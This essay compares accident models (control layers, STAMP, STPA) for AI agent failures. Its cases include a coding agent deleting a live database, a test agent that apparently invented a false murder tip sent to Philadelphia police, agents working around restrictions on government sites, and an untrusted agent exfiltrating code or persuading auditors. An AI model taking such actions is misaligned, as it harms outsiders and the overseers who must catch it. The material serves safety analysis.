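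An agent is usually much easier to stop, but stopping it may leave the work half done. Grigorev stopped his agent promptly, then had it start the cleanup before he had recovered the state file. The duplicates were costing very little, so he could have left them until the next morning.

The person taking over needs a trustworthy record of the system's state that doesn't depend on the part that may have failed. The A330 showed its pilots many consequences of the fault but no message that the speed measurements disagreed, and it did not display the angle of attack. BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator.

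The equivalent for an agent is a record from the system it has been changing, such as the cloud provider's own list of resources, because the agent's summary isn't enough. A list of what the destroy command was about to delete would have included the course database, and Grigorev would probably have recognised it, since he had spotted a problem earlier that evening from a suspiciously long list. Terraform normally shows such a list and asks for confirmation, but the command ran with automatic approval.

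A backup helps only if it survives the failure that destroys the original. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automatic process also builds a new database from the latest backup, checks that the data is readable, and keeps the new database ready as a spare. Nightly backups can still miss up to a day's changes. The one made at 2 am was about 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database at about 11 pm.

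Cloud companies can let all users undo deletions. After an agent deleted the data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, changed how deletion works. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's explanation that people using its website had 48 hours to undo a deletion, while programs using its technical interface deleted data immediately. Deletions made either way can now be undone for 48 hours. Agents tend to use the technical interface, so the old design gave less protection against their mistakes than against those of people using the website, even though agents act faster.

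Grigorev also switched on settings that block deletion, but he notes that another command can switch them off. He therefore considers it safer to give an agent no access to the live system. He has not gone that far, because a separate AWS account seemed too much trouble for one person. Instead, he reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands by hand.

**Someone must be able to work out what is wrong and fix it.** The other three conditions give people the time and information to do this. If the captain of flight 447 had returned to the cockpit with enough time to diagnose the problem, he might have made good use of his nearly 11,000 hours of experience.

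### Who recovers from ordinary trouble

Most failures with coding agents are far less dramatic. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic separately analyzed sessions that ran into trouble, meaning those with clear evidence of errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome of troubled sessions | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% for experts |
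| At least partial success | 60% | 80% to 81% for intermediate users and above |
| Abandoned | 19% | 5% to 7% for everyone else |

A session counted as abandoned if it failed and the agent had written no code. The figures are adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

Experts whose sessions ran into trouble reached verified success about as often as novices did across all their sessions. But the gap in abandonment is mostly between novices and everyone else, so a modest understanding of the task seems to be enough to keep people from giving up.

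Expertise may not cause all of this difference. A model rated expertise based partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the reverse. Someone who steers a session out of trouble will therefore get a higher rating partly because of the recovery. The study also doesn't show whether users repaired the work by hand or gave the agent better instructions, so it measures recovery in general rather than takeovers.

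This matters for deciding which skills people should keep. Someone who knows the task but can't program might still notice that a result is wrong and direct an agent to repair it. That would be enough for many failures, but Grigorev had to understand how databases, backups and state files were connected.

### Does working with AI weaken coding skill?

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested a related question in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial published in January 2026. They asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant and the others did not. In a quiz straight afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a developer would need most when taking back control. The assistant saved only a little time, and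 that difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that an assistant can reduce what people learn from a task. How people used it also seemed to matter, since those who asked for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But the trial lasted only one session and used a chat assistant, not an agent. It doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have, which is Bainbridge's claim.

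To test that claim, researchers could randomly assign experienced developers to work with or without agents for several months, then ask all of them to repair a broken system by hand. They should measure how long the repair took and whether it caused further damage. Few companies would want half their developers to give up agents for that long, but a study could restrict agents for only one kind of task.

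Companies could try Bainbridge's suggestion of letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Software teams can make a simulator at little cost by copying a system, and then break the copy. Grigorev's nightly test checks that his backups work, but it gives him no practice because a program does the restoring. Restoring one himself every few months would test both the backup and his ability to restore it.

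## Agents on live websites: control layers compared with STAMP

Grigorev discovered his loss because his own website stopped loading, but people who start an agent may see no sign of trouble when it acts on somebody else's website. In 2026, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

Much of what went wrong was outside the agent's session, so the case is useful for comparing the extended control model with STAMP, an accident model that also describes control loops but extends them to company management and government.

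### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions by several Claude models on real websites. In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog article that quotes Anthropic's account, lists the limits on the agent, which could not log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Its instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

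One page described an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. The agent wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, though the website contained no such description. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the agent left the name and contact fields empty. Leaving them empty is consistent with the rule against entering personal data, so the agent may not have broken any of its rules, unless a false tip counts as destructive.

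The agent sent the tip late on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, when the two apparently met. By the police's date, the notification came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72.

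The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. It called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

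In most of the other cases, an agent that could not complete its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) reports that the disclosures prompted the Trump administration to warn AI companies to secure their systems.

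Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but only because the police website filtered it out. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so nobody outside the company can tell how often its agents behave this way.

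The order of the review, as Rijo describes it, helps explain the delay. Anthropic began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which agents are supposed to have no internet access. It then searched other tests for equally serious incidents and, after finding none, looked for milder ones. This order was sensible, but it meant that an ordinary test with an unwise form submission was reviewed near the end.

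Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, its new tools blocked every case in the report. This is weak evidence that they will block future cases, because Anthropic presumably built them with these cases in mind.

New cases matter because earlier safeguards may not cover them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such safeguard, a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The agent in Philadelphia had been given internet access deliberately and did not try to escape, so the classifier would probably have let the tip through.

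### The tip on the four layers

The table below interprets the case through the extended control model, which Anthropic did not use. The agent's speeds are assumptions.

| Layer | What was under control | Speed | Where feedback failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The purpose and limits of the test, set by staff, and the task on each page, chosen by the agent | Before the test for staff, seconds for the agent | Apparently no person saw a task before the agent carried it out |
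| Monitoring | Whether the run stayed within its purpose and limits | 72 days before staff found the tip | Staff learned nothing from the website's owner and had not yet read the transcript |
| Regulating | Filling in the form and sending it | Perhaps a minute | The page could confirm that the form had arrived, but not how the police would treat it |
| Tracking | Finding each field and entering the text | Seconds | No known failure |

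The agent seems to have worked competently on the lower layers. The trouble began on the targeting layer. In the conference example, the office manager chose the goal and the agent carried it out. Here the instruction to make up tasks gave the agent part of the job of choosing goals, and humans influenced each choice only through a short list of prohibitions.

This suggests a remedy that would take fairly little effort. The agent could write its example tasks for a whole batch of pages before carrying out any of them, and a person or another program could remove those that would send something to a stranger. The reviewer could work slowly, because the agent would not start the tasks until the review was over.

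A faster way to stop the agent would not have helped much, because the agent did all of its harm in one action, whereas Knight's router did more harm with every minute of delay. Earlier detection would still have let Anthropic tell the police within hours that the tip was false, which would have mattered a great deal if a detective had been following it up.

### How STAMP explains accidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She was dissatisfied with models that explain an accident as a chain of events, because investigators have to choose how far back to trace the chain, and they often stop when they reach somebody to blame.

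Leveson illustrates this with the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, but the computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. She lists seven explanations of why the pilot's request to use the Rozo approach led to the wrong entry, ranging from a pilot who did not check the new course to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation data. Each is plausible, and an investigator who chose only one would miss ways of preventing future accidents.

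Event chains also explain accidents badly when no component fails. In another of her examples, a computer at an English chemical plant controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into its condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should leave all settings unchanged and sound an alarm. One day, when the computer had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the water flow, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although the computer had done exactly what its programmers intended.

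STAMP treats such an accident as a failure to enforce a **safety constraint**, a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. At the chemical plant, the constraint was that the reactor must have enough cooling water whenever it contains catalyst.

**Controllers**, which may be people, organisations or machines, enforce the constraints. Leveson arranges them in a hierarchy. Legislators and regulators set constraints for companies, managers set them for projects and operations, and operators and computers enforce them on the physical process. Information about how well the constraints are working should travel back up the hierarchy. Every controller needs a goal, a way to act, information about the state of the process, and a model of the process.

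The **process model** is the controller's set of assumptions about the current state and how it can change. Many accidents happen because this model is wrong. The trainee captain on flight 214 thought the autothrottle was controlling the airspeed, so he had no reason to add thrust himself.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

STAMP is a theory of accidents, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method based on it for finding hazards before accidents happen. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram of the controllers, with their commands and feedback. They then work out how each command could become unsafe. Finally, they work out why a command might become unsafe.

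In the third stage, the analysts ask the same four questions about every command. The examples in this table are invented and concern a supervisor's command to pause an agent before it sends a form:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The agent sends a false statement to the police |
| The controller gives it, and this causes a hazard | The pause leaves a half-finished booking that blocks a hospital appointment |
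| The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The supervisor pauses the agent just after it has sent the form |
| The command lasts too long or not long enough | The supervisor lifts the pause before checking the other forms in the queue |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful, because people tend to assume a safety measure can only be missing or late. Anthropic's suspension of internet access could also last too long. Anthropic would then learn less from its evaluations about how agents behave on the real websites where customers will use them.

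### The same case in STAMP

The next table applies STAMP to the Philadelphia tip. It is again an interpretation, and several of the beliefs are guesses based on what people did. For the agent, "belief" is shorthand for the assumption that best fits its output.

| Controller | Constraint it was responsible for | What it believed | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Take none of the forbidden actions | The message was example content for a test | Any sign that a real person might act on the message |
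| The test's designers | Keep the test from affecting outsiders | The list of forbidden actions covered the harmful ones | A record of each form sent, soon after the agent sent it |
| Staff reviewing transcripts | Find harmful actions quickly | Serious security incidents were the most urgent | An alert about ordinary tests |
| Anthropic's management | Decide which tests may use live websites | Existing safeguards were good enough | Regular reports of unintended actions |
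| The police website's operators | Keep false tips away from detectives | The tip was ordinary spam | Any sign of who had sent it |
| The federal government | Keep companies' tests from interfering with public websites | Probably nothing, until Anthropic briefed it | Prompt reports from AI companies |

The agent's row is the least certain. Anthropic wrote that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. The page showed that the form belonged to the police, so the agent had access to some of the relevant information.

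Correcting an agent's process model may not be enough to prevent harmful actions. In its assessment of earlier and more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, even though, in its output, it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. STAMP can account for this, because a controller with an accurate process model can still have a bad rule for choosing actions.

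### What each analysis misses

The two tables divide the case differently because the layers of the extended control model are functions, while the levels in STAMP are controllers with authority over those below them, such as a manager who can cancel a test. In the extended control model, one agent can work on all four layers, and several people can share a single layer.

STAMP therefore makes it easier to see that somebody needed to make sure the test did not mislead outsiders, and to have the authority to stop it if it did. Nobody seems to have had this job, although the agent had its list of prohibitions. In the extended control model, the requirement not to mislead outsiders would belong to the targeting layer, but the model does not specify who in a company should set it.

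A STAMP analysis also includes the police. Their spam filter was the control that worked, although Anthropic had nothing to do with it. But the filter also hid the problem. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have discovered that it was false and traced it long before Anthropic did. An analyst using the extended control model would probably draw the boundary around the agent and Anthropic's staff, and so miss both effects.

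STAMP also makes it easier to examine the nine days between the discovery and the call to the police. Anthropic said it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. Waiting for the review is reasonable for a minor software fault, but a police department investigating a murder would want to know about a possible false tip before the review was finished.

The extended control model makes it easier to see that the agent was choosing its own goals. A STAMP diagram would probably show the agent as one box that receives instructions and acts on websites, whether staff had specified every task or asked the agent to invent them. A careful analyst could split the box to separate choosing goals from carrying them out, but the extended control model's layers already do this.

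The control layers also draw attention to the difference in speed between sending the form, which took about a minute, and finding it, which took 72 days. In STAMP, Leveson includes delays among the ways control can fail, and analysts using STPA check for commands that come too late. But neither STAMP nor STPA sorts the loops by how fast they run, so an analyst could fill in the whole STAMP table without noticing that the agent might complete thousands of tasks between two reviews.

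The two methods complement each other. STAMP helps to assign responsibilities, and the layers help to find checks that are too slow for the work they cover. Someone planning a test of agents on live websites could use both in an afternoon if the plan is simple. If there had been time for only one, STAMP would probably have been the better choice in this case, because having no one responsible for outsiders seems a more basic problem than the slow review.

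This judgement benefits from hindsight, since either table is easy to fill in once the outcome is known. For a fairer comparison, researchers could give two groups of engineers the plan of a similar test before it starts and have each group use a different method. The researchers would then record how many of the later problems each group had predicted, how many false alarms it had raised and how long it had taken.

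### Leveson's criticism of Safety-II

Leveson has also criticised Hollnagel's later work. Hollnagel contrasted Safety-II, his study of why work usually goes well, with Safety-I, his name for the conventional approach of investigating and preventing failures. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson objected that his Safety-I was a caricature, because engineers in fields such as aviation and defence had for decades analysed hazards before accidents happened, rather than simply waiting for something to fail.

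She also thought Safety-II relied too heavily on workers to adapt to problems that designers should have removed, and doubted that studying successful work would reveal enough about how to prevent losses. The case of the man who lost his thumb at the circular saw supports her view. He had made 1,500 cuts without injury, all successful by any ordinary measure, and concluded from them that he didn't need the push stick.

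Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite had already answered part of this in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), a white paper on health care. They wanted to combine the two approaches and still try to prevent failures. They argued that nobody can specify real work completely, so people constantly adjust it to the circumstances. These adjustments explain why work usually goes well and why it sometimes fails, so an organisation that examines only failures will misunderstand both.

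This is a good reply to the charge that Safety-II would neglect hazards, but not to the charge of caricature, which depends on what safety engineers were actually doing. The dispute seems smaller in practice than the names suggest, because Leveson wants controllers to have accurate process models and good feedback, which people need to adapt well.

Her criticism mostly does not apply to the layered models. Both are older than Safety-II, and neither depends on the idea that successes are more informative than failures. They also share much with STAMP, including feedback loops, goals passed from higher layers to lower ones, and the need for a model of the process.

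The criticism is partly right. The extended control model describes how people and machines keep control, so an analyst can easily end up asking what the supervisor should have noticed. In the Philadelphia case, apparently nobody was watching the agent at the time, so skill or flexibility would not have helped. Whoever designed the test had to provide the remedy. The model allows this conclusion, but STAMP leads to it more directly.

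### STPA studies of AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to a company that lets an AI agent do research on its confidential code. The company does not know whether the agent is trustworthy, so other models and human auditors check its work. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this arrangement. Mylius wanted to know whether STPA would find causes of harm that a less structured analysis could miss.

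The system had 14 parts, counting the internet outside the company. Mylius drew on a list of 18 hazards but concentrated on one, that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. He selected four unsafe control actions and worked out one way in which each could happen. The causes included:

- Staff detect an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent, and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
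- A program orders a reset of the agent's memory, but a bug prevents it from working and nothing confirms the result.
- The agent's messages persuade a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

The causes are technical, human and organisational, and some involve no broken component. They are also realistic, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, the year after Mylius published his analysis.

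The study supports the modest claim that STPA can find important causes in a system of this kind, but it doesn't show that STPA finds more than other methods. The researchers who sketched the safety case had not tried to be exhaustive, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might produce similar results. He also chose the four unsafe actions to show a range of causes, so that range partly reflects his selection.

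STPA examines only the losses listed at the start, and all six in Mylius's example are losses to the AI company, such as stolen intellectual property, a damaged reputation or a fine. He notes that a full analysis may include other people's losses. If Anthropic's engineers had started from a similar list, the Philadelphia tip would have appeared only as a risk to the company's reputation or legal position, and they might have ranked it very low.

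Mylius cites other researchers who have applied STPA to AI. Rismani and colleagues (2024) used case studies to trace how unsafe control actions could lead to losses in narrower AI systems, and Ayvali (2025) applied the method to the process of developing AI. Widening the analysis to include development would suit the Philadelphia case, because the harm arose while a company was testing a model, not while a customer was using it.

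Mylius cites a pilot study at Google to answer the common objection that STPA takes too much work for companies that release new models every few months. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects. Fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, though hindsight may have influenced the estimate if the engineers already knew about the incidents.

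Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, since STPA breaks it into small, well-defined steps. A model could easily ask the four questions about every command in a large system, where a tired engineer might miss some. People should probably still choose the losses, because that choice determines whose interests the analysis protects.
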